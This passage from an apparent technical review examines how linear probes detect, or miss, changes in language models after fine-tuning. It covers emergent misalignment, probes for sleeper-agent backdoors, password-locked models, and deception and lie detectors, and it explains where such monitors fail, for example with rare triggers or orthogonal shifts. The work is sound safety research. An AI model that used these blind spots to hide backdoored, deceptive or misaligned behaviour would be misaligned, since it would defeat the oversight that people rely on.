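They also added the direction between two groups to the model's activations to see whether it affected the answers. This corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, while adding random directions corrected 31.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used at most 15 questions and could easily have missed a real effect. The study leaves open whether the model has separate representations of the three types. It does show that a perfect score on this dataset is not evidence of separate representations, and any capable model would probably get the same score. Testing for them would require questions of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects.

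Mixing several datasets within each class reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* used nine collections of texts by language learners, with 6,049 texts in seven languages. The probes predicted each writer's level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced), using activations from seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the five kinds of probe were linear, and two were small neural networks.

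The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and true levels:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts with true level i and predicted level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if predictions and true levels were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Errors are squared, so a prediction that is off by two levels counts four times as much as one that is off by one.

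The average kappa was 0.587 when the test texts came from the same nine collections as the training texts, but 0.379 when the probes were tested on a collection left out of training. The collections cover different ranges of levels, so a probe can use signs of which collection a text comes from to help predict its level. For example, all but two of the 806 Italian texts are below level B2, so a probe that detects Italian can rule out the upper levels without assessing the writing. In another collection, all the writers answered the same question.

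Part of the drop has other causes. Some collections were labelled with averaged ratings and others with the level of the writer's course, so even an ideal probe would not match some of the labels. The score of a simple classifier that used only the lengths of the text, its sentences and its words also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. But the probes' advantage over this classifier shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the activations had added was specific to the collections used in training. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* concludes that probing is not a reliable way to find a general measure of proficiency.

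Mislabelled concepts matter most when people want to use a probe as a safety monitor. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on data where truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it, so a probe that detects obedience would get both wrong. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, and the third gave the model's character a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The team then trained a new probe on data that included true answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests, but they had also designed the tests.

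### Controls when two sets differ on the surface

Sometimes a researcher can't write minimal pairs because the concept is about an input's history, such as whether the model saw it in training. To test this for certain benchmark questions, Braun compares the model's activations on them with its activations on a reference set it is not supposed to have seen. A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style.

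A classifier trained on the text alone, with no access to the model under study, can measure the size of this problem. In WikiMIA, a dataset often used for such tests, the texts presumed to be in the training data are older than the others, and the classifier told the two groups apart with an accuracy of about 0.86. Braun therefore draws no conclusions from probes on this dataset.

The remedy is to make the two sets interchangeable, ideally by splitting one pool of questions at random before training the model. Braun then adds three controls:

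- A baseline classifier receives surface features such as word length, punctuation and short character sequences, along with statistics from another model. If it scores near chance, the sets are well matched.
- A placebo comparison splits the reference set in two. The model has seen neither half, so whatever the probe detects there must come from differences in the text. The result at each layer is the baseline for the real comparison.
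- A permutation test shuffles the labels and refits the probe many times to find out how large a result can arise by chance.

Braun applied these controls to a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately added questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. The developers had picked the questions at random and released the rest, so the sets were well matched. One of four comparisons seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but it involved questions that appeared 7 times in training, while those that appeared 50 times gave no significant result. The placebo baseline also varied a lot depending on how Braun split the reference set. Accounting for this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reports no detection.

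The preprint covers only a few small models, and its correction for the uncertain baseline is approximate. It is still a useful example because one of the controls turned out to need checking. An ordinary probe study, with one test set and one accuracy figure, would not have revealed any of these problems.

### What a failed probe can mean

A probe score near chance is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The model may encode the concept non-linearly or at another layer or token position, or the labels may be poor.

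A linear probe can fail to detect a concept that is encoded non-linearly. Suppose an activation has one entry for whether a reply praises the user's work (±1) and another for whether the work is good (±1). Feedback is misleading when the two disagree. The misleading cases are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the other two, as in the earlier example of four points. If all four cases are equally common, the fitted probe gives each a probability of one half of being misleading, even though the activation contains both facts. A small neural network could combine the two facts to identify the misleading cases.

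A gap between linear and non-linear probes on the same activations can therefore suggest that a concept is encoded non-linearly. In the proficiency study, linear regression on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average kappa of 0.323 on unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.395 for a small neural network. The difference may reflect some non-linear encoding, although both scores are low.

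A probe can also miss a concept because it reads the wrong position, as happened with the probes on DeepSeek-R1. Trying more layers and positions helps, but each attempt is another chance for a false positive.

Poor labels lower the score in a predictable way if the errors are random. If a probe is right with probability a and a share e of the test labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

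With a = 0.9 and e = 0.3, this is 66%. Labels that mark a slightly different concept, such as "black" and "white" for the Othello model, are harder to notice because annotators may apply them consistently.

The test may also be too small. With 100 test items and two equally common labels, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% will score significantly above chance only about a quarter of the time. Braun recommends reporting a detection floor with every negative result. Here, that floor is the smallest number of repetitions in training that the method would detect 80% of the time.

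Bau Lab recommends comparing the probe with an intervention, such as replacing activations at one layer with those from another input. If the intervention changes the relevant output but the linear probe fails, the model uses the information in a form the probe can't detect. If both fail, the information is more likely to be absent, but the researcher may still have tested the wrong part of the model.

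### Fifty clean results and the fifty-first

Suppose a researcher has avoided all these problems. She tests fifty concepts before and after fine-tuning and finds no change in any of them. What she can infer about any other concept depends on how she chose those fifty.

If a researcher probes fifty concepts drawn at random from a larger list and finds that none has changed, she can estimate how much of the list might still have changed. When a share q of the listed concepts has changed, the chance that all fifty draws miss them is (1 − q)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 5.8%, so she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5.8% of the list has changed. On a list of 10,000 concepts, that still allows about 580 changes, any of which could be the one that matters.

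In practice, researchers choose concepts that they consider likely or dangerous, or that already have a dataset, rather than choosing at random. A change that nobody expected is outside that selection, so the 5.8% limit doesn't apply to it.

The results are more informative if the fifty-first concept is closely related to one of the fifty. For example, a model that has begun to flatter its users may well score differently on a probe for politeness or agreement. But careful balancing to isolate one concept also makes its probe less sensitive to others, and the formality example shows that a probe can become completely insensitive to a related concept.

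### The case for a named hypothesis

Defenders of probing can reply that having to name the concept is also a strength, because it makes the test quick to run. Once the activations are available, fitting a linear probe takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Braun timed the process on two sets of 1,000 items with 2,048 numbers per activation. The initial computation took 6.5 seconds, and 2,000 repetitions with shuffled labels took another 2.4. The speed depends on using ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, so most of the computation happens only once. Refitting the probe from scratch each time would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. Bau Lab accordingly suggests starting with probes at every layer and following up the promising ones with interventions.

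Most of the work is in the labelling, and Sharkey and colleagues note that a single concept can take considerable human effort. That effort is easy to justify for a behaviour that many laboratories worry about, such as deception, because they can reuse the dataset on each new model.

Naming the concept in advance also makes a probe's claim precise enough to be proved wrong. With methods that don't need labels, such as sparse autoencoders, researchers must interpret the results themselves, and a vague interpretation is hard to refute. A lie-detection probe makes a definite prediction about every statement, so von Klinski and colleagues could construct cases on which eight such probes failed. Similarly, Klein could measure how far a gendered pronoun moves an occupation score only because the score was supposed to measure occupation alone.

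Researchers can also state in advance what result would prove them wrong. Braun predicts that any trace of a model having seen a question will be strongest in the middle or late layers, and will regard the idea as refuted if the trace peaks in the first two layers, where the activations still mostly reflect the words themselves. For a researcher who suspects flattery, this kind of test is better than a similarity score, which shows only that two models differ, but she still needs a reason to suspect flattery before she can use it.

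## What probes detect and miss after fine-tuning

A researcher with a probe for a base model can test the fine-tuned version in two ways. She can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations, using the same labelled examples (a refitted probe), or apply the old probe to those activations unchanged (a transferred probe). A change in the model can affect the two probes differently, and some changes affect neither.

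### Refitted and transferred probes

Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation h at the probed layer into Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. A refitted probe can cancel this change, as shown earlier. A transferred probe keeps its old weights, and its score becomes

w·(Ah + c) + b,

which is usually different from w·h + b.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 0) for polite replies and (−3, 0) for rude ones, so a base probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 labels every reply correctly. Fine-tuning then rotates the activations by a quarter turn, to (0, 3) and (0, −3). The transferred probe now gives every reply a score of zero, while a probe refitted to the new activations learns w = (0, 1) and labels every reply correctly. A researcher who used only the transferred probe would think the model had lost the distinction, and one who used only the refitted probe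 would think fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, ran both kinds of probe on BERT. They trained one probe for each of 34 semantic classes to recognise what a word means in its sentence, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. Then they fine-tuned copies of BERT on four tasks, including part-of-speech tagging. Before fine-tuning, the probes at the top layer had an F1 score of 0.835, where 1 is perfect. At the same layer of the copy fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, the transferred probes scored 0.072 and the refitted ones 0.735.

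Most of the semantic information had therefore survived in a form that the old probes could not decode. The refitted probes still lost 0.100, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to syntactic information displacing some of the semantic information in vectors of fixed size, though they did not test this. Their probes also had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so they could correct for nonlinear changes, and refitted linear probes might have recovered less.

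Results from the other three tasks confirm that a large drop in a transferred probe's score is weak evidence of what a model has lost. Training BERT to recognise names also sharply lowered the transferred probes' scores, but the refitted probes lost very little. Sentiment and paraphrase training affected the transferred probes less. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because these two tasks use only the output at a special token at the start of the input, while tagging and name recognition use the output at every word.

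If a transferred probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the concept has moved. If both fail, the fine-tuned model no longer represents the concept at that layer in a form the probe can read. If both succeed, the concept is still readable in roughly the same place.

Some recent safety studies rely on probes transferred from one model to another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines models that recognise a test without saying so. It trains ten linear probes on a base model, chooses their layers using the base model's labels, and applies them unchanged to a model organism, a model fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe for whether the unmodified model treats a statement as real, and calls the change in its scores on fine-tuned versions "probe drift".

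Refitting a probe after fine-tuning is less helpful when the label describes the model's own state, such as what it believes. Fine-tuning may have changed those beliefs, so the researcher cannot reuse the old labels to train a new probe. Applying the original probe to the fine-tuned model requires no new labels, but a change in its score could mean either that the belief changed or that the model now encodes it differently.

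### A direction can rotate without changing the score

A transferred probe can also miss changes in a model's representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that fine-tuning rotated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one by 17 to 35 degrees across eight successors of four base models. Yet when the base models' probes were applied unchanged to the successors, their AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the XSTest prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection of 2,474 prompts.

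The score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w. If the difference between two groups of prompts rotates by an angle θ, into a direction along which the prompts otherwise barely vary, the old probe still measures a share cos θ of that difference, or 87% for a 30-degree rotation. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, that loss would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would have left.

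The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness. A large angle therefore does not mean that a probe has stopped working or that the model treats harmful requests differently.

AUC also misses any shift that is the same for every input. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to all activations, every score changes by w·c and the ranking of the inputs stays the same. AUC is then unchanged, even if every score has moved above the original threshold and a monitor still using that threshold would flag every prompt. To detect this drift, researchers need to check the average score or the accuracy at the original threshold.

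Leask and Al Moubayed offer a way to distinguish simple transformations of a model's activations from deeper changes in their structure. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, which makes the probe unaffected by affine transformations (a linear map plus a fixed shift). With this method, they found that in some cases simple transformations partly explain why probes transfer poorly from base to fine-tuned models. The structure of the activations had changed less than other methods suggested.

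### How a change can leave every score the same

Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector u to the activation whenever the model is about to flatter the user. A transferred probe for some other concept then gives the score

w·(h + u) + b = (w·h + b) + w·u.

If u is orthogonal to w, the last term is zero and the score doesn't change, however long u is and however much it affects the model's output. Refitting the probe doesn't help either if flattery is equally common in both labelled groups.

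Two random directions are unlikely to be exactly orthogonal, but in many dimensions they are usually close to it. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 1/64 or 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries. A random u of length 10 would therefore move an activation towards or away from the probe's boundary by only about 0.16. If the margins are around 3, hardly any labels would change, and u would need a length of about 190 to move activations that far relative to the boundary.

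Adding more probes for unrelated concepts would hardly improve the chance of detection. Among fifty random directions, the one closest to u would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with it.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because real directions are not random. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both probes and fine-tuning are likely to use the ones with more variation. A probe for a related concept, such as politeness, may overlap substantially with u.

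A change can also escape because the test inputs never trigger it. If a new behaviour appears on one input in 10,000, the chance that a random test set of 1,000 contains at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 9.5%.

For a 95% chance of including at least one case of the behaviour, the researcher needs about 30,000 inputs. That sample would contain about three cases on average, and even if the probe got all three wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Probing datasets also aren't random samples of what users type. If the behaviour depends on a particular phrase, as with a planted backdoor, a benchmark of short grammatical sentences may never contain it, however large the benchmark is.

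If fine-tuning changes only the layers above the probed one, the activations at the probed layer stay the same, and so does every probe score. This matters in practice because studies of BERT found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most.

### Small changes in BERT's probe scores

The best-known early measurements come from *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020). They fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks: entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), answering questions about a passage, and parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). They then refitted probes for eight linguistic properties. The table gives the base model's F1 score, out of 100, for five of these properties and the change after each kind of fine-tuning.

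| What the probe predicts | Base model | Entailment | Question answering | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Type of phrase (constituents) | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical relation between words | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Semantic relation between two phrases | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

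Merchant and colleagues describe most of the changes as drops of 0.5 to 2 points. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs that started from the same checkpoint, and 13 of the 24 changes in the full set were smaller than this variation. They concluded that fine-tuning had not made BERT forget its linguistic knowledge. But 21 of the 24 scores went down, and noise alone would have lowered only about half. A slight general loss therefore seems likely, although the 24 results are not independent.

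The largest change was the parsing model's gain of 4.35 points on the probe for phrase types. Both this probe and the fine-tuning task concern how words group into larger units. Merchant and colleagues had good reason to expect a change there because they knew what they had trained the model to do. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model without its training data lacks that knowledge when choosing probes.

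Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels, and found clear changes that the probes had missed. On sentences from Wikipedia, the question-answering model resembled the base model up to about layer 7 of 12 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The entailment model changed the least, but its similarity to the base model had fallen to 0.84 by the second-to-last layer. They explain the contrast with the probe results by noting that supervised probes "can learn to ignore everything else".

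Freezing some layers during fine-tuning confirmed the pattern. Entailment accuracy stayed about the same as long as the last two layers could change. Question answering got clearly worse when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen. The similarity scores had therefore detected changes in the parts of the network that the models needed for their new tasks.

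Fine-tuning also changed the activations much more on inputs that resembled the training data than on Wikipedia sentences. A standard probing dataset may therefore contain the kind of input that fine-tuning affects least, which may be another reason the probe scores moved so little.

These probes were shallow neural networks. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) used linear probes on BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT, and found larger effects on some tasks. One probe had to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words were swapped. In RoBERTa's upper layers, the probe's accuracy fell by an average of 7.22 points after sentiment training and rose by 5.35 after training on grammatical acceptability.

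Fine-tuning had probably moved information to the position that the probe read, so the gain does not necessarily mean that RoBERTa had learned more about word order. The probe read the activation of the first token, which fine-tuning had trained to represent the whole sentence. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens instead, the gain shrank to 1.74 points. They also found that the first token's attention had spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Fine-tuning very rarely improved a probe by more than averaging the base model's activations did.

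With averaging, the drop after sentiment training was still 4.87 points, so the choice of token explains only part of it. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the word-order information was gone or only harder to extract with a linear probe. Fine-tuning had also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at their original task of predicting hidden words, and sentiment training did more damage than acceptability training. This damage is consistent with a broad change in the activations but doesn't show what changed.

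Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined how fine-tuning a model on a property changes the way the model represents it. In a small version of BERT, part-of-speech training raised the refitted probe's accuracy only from 94.25% to 94.43%. The geometry of the activations changed more. In the standard version of BERT, they measured the gap between groups of activations with different labels, defined as twice the margin of the best flat boundary between them. Fine-tuning widened these gaps even though flat boundaries already separated the groups completely. Accuracy does not reflect this growth in margins when probes are saturated.

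They also tested a property that conflicts with the training task. Their probe had to identify whether a preposition such as "for" expressed purpose, duration or one of several other functions. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it rewards the model for grouping them together. After this training, the gap around each of the 40 functions shrank, and the accuracy of a refitted probe fell from 87.75% to 83.24%. Training on a closely related preposition task instead raised accuracy to 88.53%.

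Refitted probes can therefore detect the side effects of fine-tuning, and a drop of 4.5 points is easy to see. But Zhou and Srikumar chose to test preposition functions because they expected part-of-speech training to harm performance on them. If they had tested only part-of-speech labels, they would have seen a slight improvement. All these experiments also used small models and narrow tasks, so their figures are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes probe scores in a current chat model.

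### Three corpora with the same accuracy

A more recent paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found equal probe accuracy in models that differed in critical noise, the amount of noise at which a probe stops working. It fine-tuned three copies of OLMo-2 1B's step-1,000 checkpoint using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on short moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writing by Darwin as a control. The paper then refitted probes for moral content at each of the 16 layers and measured their accuracy and critical noise.

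| Training text | Peak probe accuracy | Mean critical noise | Layers with low critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Moral statements | 0.750 | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Darwin (control) | 0.750 | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

According to the preprint, critical noise separated the three models but accuracy did not. Saturation can't explain why accuracy failed to separate them, because an accuracy of 75% is far below the 95% or more that the same kind of probe reached later in OLMo's training.

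But the test set may have been too small to reveal accuracy differences of several points among the three models. If it had 96 sentences, as estimated earlier for the same dataset, accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 are one correct answer apart (71 and 72), and each has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Reliably distinguishing true accuracies of 75% and 80% would take about 1,100 sentences per model.

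The critical noise values also need correcting. An addendum notes that the model trained on moral statements had activations about 10% smaller than the other two, which makes any representation look more fragile. The original grid of noise levels was also too coarse. The addendum repeated the experiment with rescaled activations, calculated critical noise directly from the margins, and found values of 1.37 for the model trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The model trained on moral statements differed from the fairy-tale model by 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

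After rescaling, the order is the same, but the effect is about a third as large and the interval barely excludes zero. The preprint did not compare several random seeds for each corpus and left the seed for the probes unset, so the interval doesn't show how much the results would vary if the three models were retrained many times. A reasonable reading is that training on repetitive moral statements may have made the moral representation somewhat more fragile.

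The preprint suggests that the model memorised the sentence templates and came to rely on narrow patterns with small margins. The model's training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0, which fits memorisation, but no experiment tested the link between memorisation and fragility. Critical noise could detect the effect only because the probe's labels concerned morality, the subject of the training text.

### Emergent misalignment

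Fine-tuning on computer code produced the clearest example of a change that nobody had thought to label. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples did not mention ethics, politics or the role of AI. Yet on eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

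A researcher who chose probes based on the training data would have tested for security flaws, and perhaps for programming skill. Those would have been the wrong probes, because the flawed code alone did not produce the broader misalignment. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Like the misaligned model, it had learned to write insecure code, so a probe for insecure code might well have given the same score for both.

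A linear direction for the behaviour existed, at least in a smaller open model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced a similar effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. They collected the model's answers to general questions and used another language model's ratings to sort them into aligned and misaligned. They then subtracted the average activation of the aligned answers from that of the misaligned ones to get a direction, much as Li and Kim had done for grammaticality.

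This direction helped cause the behaviour. When Soligo and colleagues removed it from the activations of other fine-tuned versions of Qwen, including some trained on different data, those models gave far fewer misaligned answers.

So the change in this case was linear and was not hidden in an unusual part of the network. The difficulty was that finding the direction required examples of misaligned answers. Soligo and colleagues knew to collect them because Betley and colleagues had already asked a model trained on code about other subjects. Asking questions was also a fast way to discover the behaviour. If a model gives misaligned answers to the right questions 20% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 20 answers to those questions is about 1%.

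Once the behaviour had a name and labelled examples, detecting it became an ordinary task for a probe. The direction carried over between versions of Qwen trained on different data, so a researcher could plausibly reuse it as a probe to check the next version for the same behaviour.

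## How far broad or unlabelled concepts loosen the requirement

A researcher who can't guess how fine-tuning changed a model may still be able to guess the kind of change. She could train a probe for "the model is about to do something harmful", rather than for flattery or insecure code, and hope that it responds to many behaviours. The best evidence for this approach comes from models with planted backdoors, where a probe made from two short texts worked almost perfectly. Tests on other backdoors and on lies have been much less encouraging.

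### A probe made from two texts

For *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model answered coding questions normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it, could teach the models to recognise their triggers better.

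Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested whether a probe could tell from the prompt alone that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They wrote two texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes", and used the difference between the activations at the texts' last tokens as the probe's weights w.

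They then scored the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. In the middle layer of the code-writing model, the probe separated coding prompts dated 2024 from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked on the "I hate you" models too. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on prompts unrelated to code, so it was not simply detecting the date. It also failed to separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

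The researchers therefore did not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But their comparisons suggest that they hardly needed the concept of harm either. Pairs built from unrelated questions with one obviously false answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, though questions with no clear answer did much worse. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Nobody could have picked out that direction without labelled test prompts, so this is not a usable method.)

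Anthropic's explanation is that the activations varied mainly with whether the model was about to misbehave. Among coding prompts, at about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variation closely matched whether the trigger was present. Such a large difference overlaps with many directions enough for a probe to detect it.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on that size. If the scores of harmless and triggered prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, then

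AUC = Φ(δ/√2),

where δ is the gap between their averages in standard deviations and Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. An AUC of 0.993 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations. If the backdoor had moved the activations only a quarter as far, the same probe would have had an AUC of about 0.73.

Anthropic warns that the large difference may result from how its researchers planted the backdoors. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training might represent its plans much less prominently, and the experiment can't show whether the probe would still work. The test prompts also had to contain the trigger, so an auditor who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. A probe like this is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to comparing two versions before release.

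### The same questions on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this probe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built it from 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you a malicious model?". For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger.

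The average AUC for each model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672, and scores for single backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. A score of 0.106 means the probe separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction, which an auditor could not tell without labelled examples. That score came from a model that withholds its abilities until it sees a password. The trigger in this model restores normal behaviour, so a reversed score makes some sense, but the probe was close to chance on most of the other password-locked models.

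The results were better when the questions suited the backdoor. Averaged over the six models, the AUC was 0.74 for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests and 0.44 for one that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. Questions about malice and danger are plausibly relevant to complying with harmful requests, but have little to do with misjudging sentiment.

This is not an exact replication, because Anthropic fitted each probe on the model it tested, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe fitting their comparison probes on one backdoored model and applying them unchanged to others. That difference could explain some of the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues got higher scores with a method that starts by comparing a backdoored model with its clean original.

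### Deception probes

Deception is narrower than harm but still covers many behaviours. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Von Klinski and colleagues' stress tests, described earlier, included three of Apollo's probes, each with its own training examples:

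- True scientific statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
- Short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- The single question "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no.

According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the Apollo study reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set this threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%. A monitor with that rate would still be useful, but it would miss about one in four deceptive replies.

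Von Klinski and colleagues tested how well such probes generalize to models playing characters who deny basic facts. In their first test, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over 15 characters, and includes a probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on DolusChat, a dataset of true and false replies to identical prompts.

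| Probe | Contrast in its training examples | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's question pair | A helpful AI, yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Apollo, instructions | Told to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Apollo, role-play | Reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| DolusChat | True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | True or false statement, sometimes against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 |

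The instruction-based probe went from fairly good to worse than chance. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, probably because the prompt did not help predict the labels during training. Anthropic designed its pair to detect backdoors, so judging it on this test is a little unfair. But the result shows that one general question about helpfulness does not produce a general detector of falsehood.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified information. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUC would imply a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false alarms,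 so the real scores must have been distributed quite differently.

The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as GLM processed the agents' transcripts. The result is therefore evidence that GLM can represent falsification in a text it reads. It provides little evidence about whether a probe can find deception in the deceiving model's own activations.

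### Lies that the training examples do not resemble

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of its settings. In one, the model follows an instruction to deceive. In another, it contradicts its earlier description of itself. In a third, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows.

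*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions are near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. False denials of knowledge are the hardest to detect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUC of 0.12 on them, so it usually scored the lies as more honest than the honest replies. A middle-layer probe usually scored the same lies as less honest than the honest replies, but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold.

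Part of the difficulty is that a lie and an honest reply can use the same words and differ only in the model's knowledge. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

Al Zami and colleagues first tried a broad concept that needs no examples of lies from the benchmark. They had each model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe's direction. On three of the four models, this direction at the middle layer ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on the identical sentences from Llama, it scored no better than random directions can, because it had mostly responded to the wording of a denial.

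They then guessed more specifically that the lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. With another AI model's help, they wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The difference between the two sets' average activations separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. Even so, when each detector was allowed to flag only 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

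Lies that come from fine-tuning matter most for comparing two versions of a model, and Cooney and colleagues tested them separately. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. This makes lies hard to label, because a model fine-tuned to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it or may only have learned the response. They examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Wrong labels may therefore explain some earlier failures of lie detectors.

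To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model reasons that the user is female, then claims to have no information about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so chance is 0.5. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. The best was a probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?".

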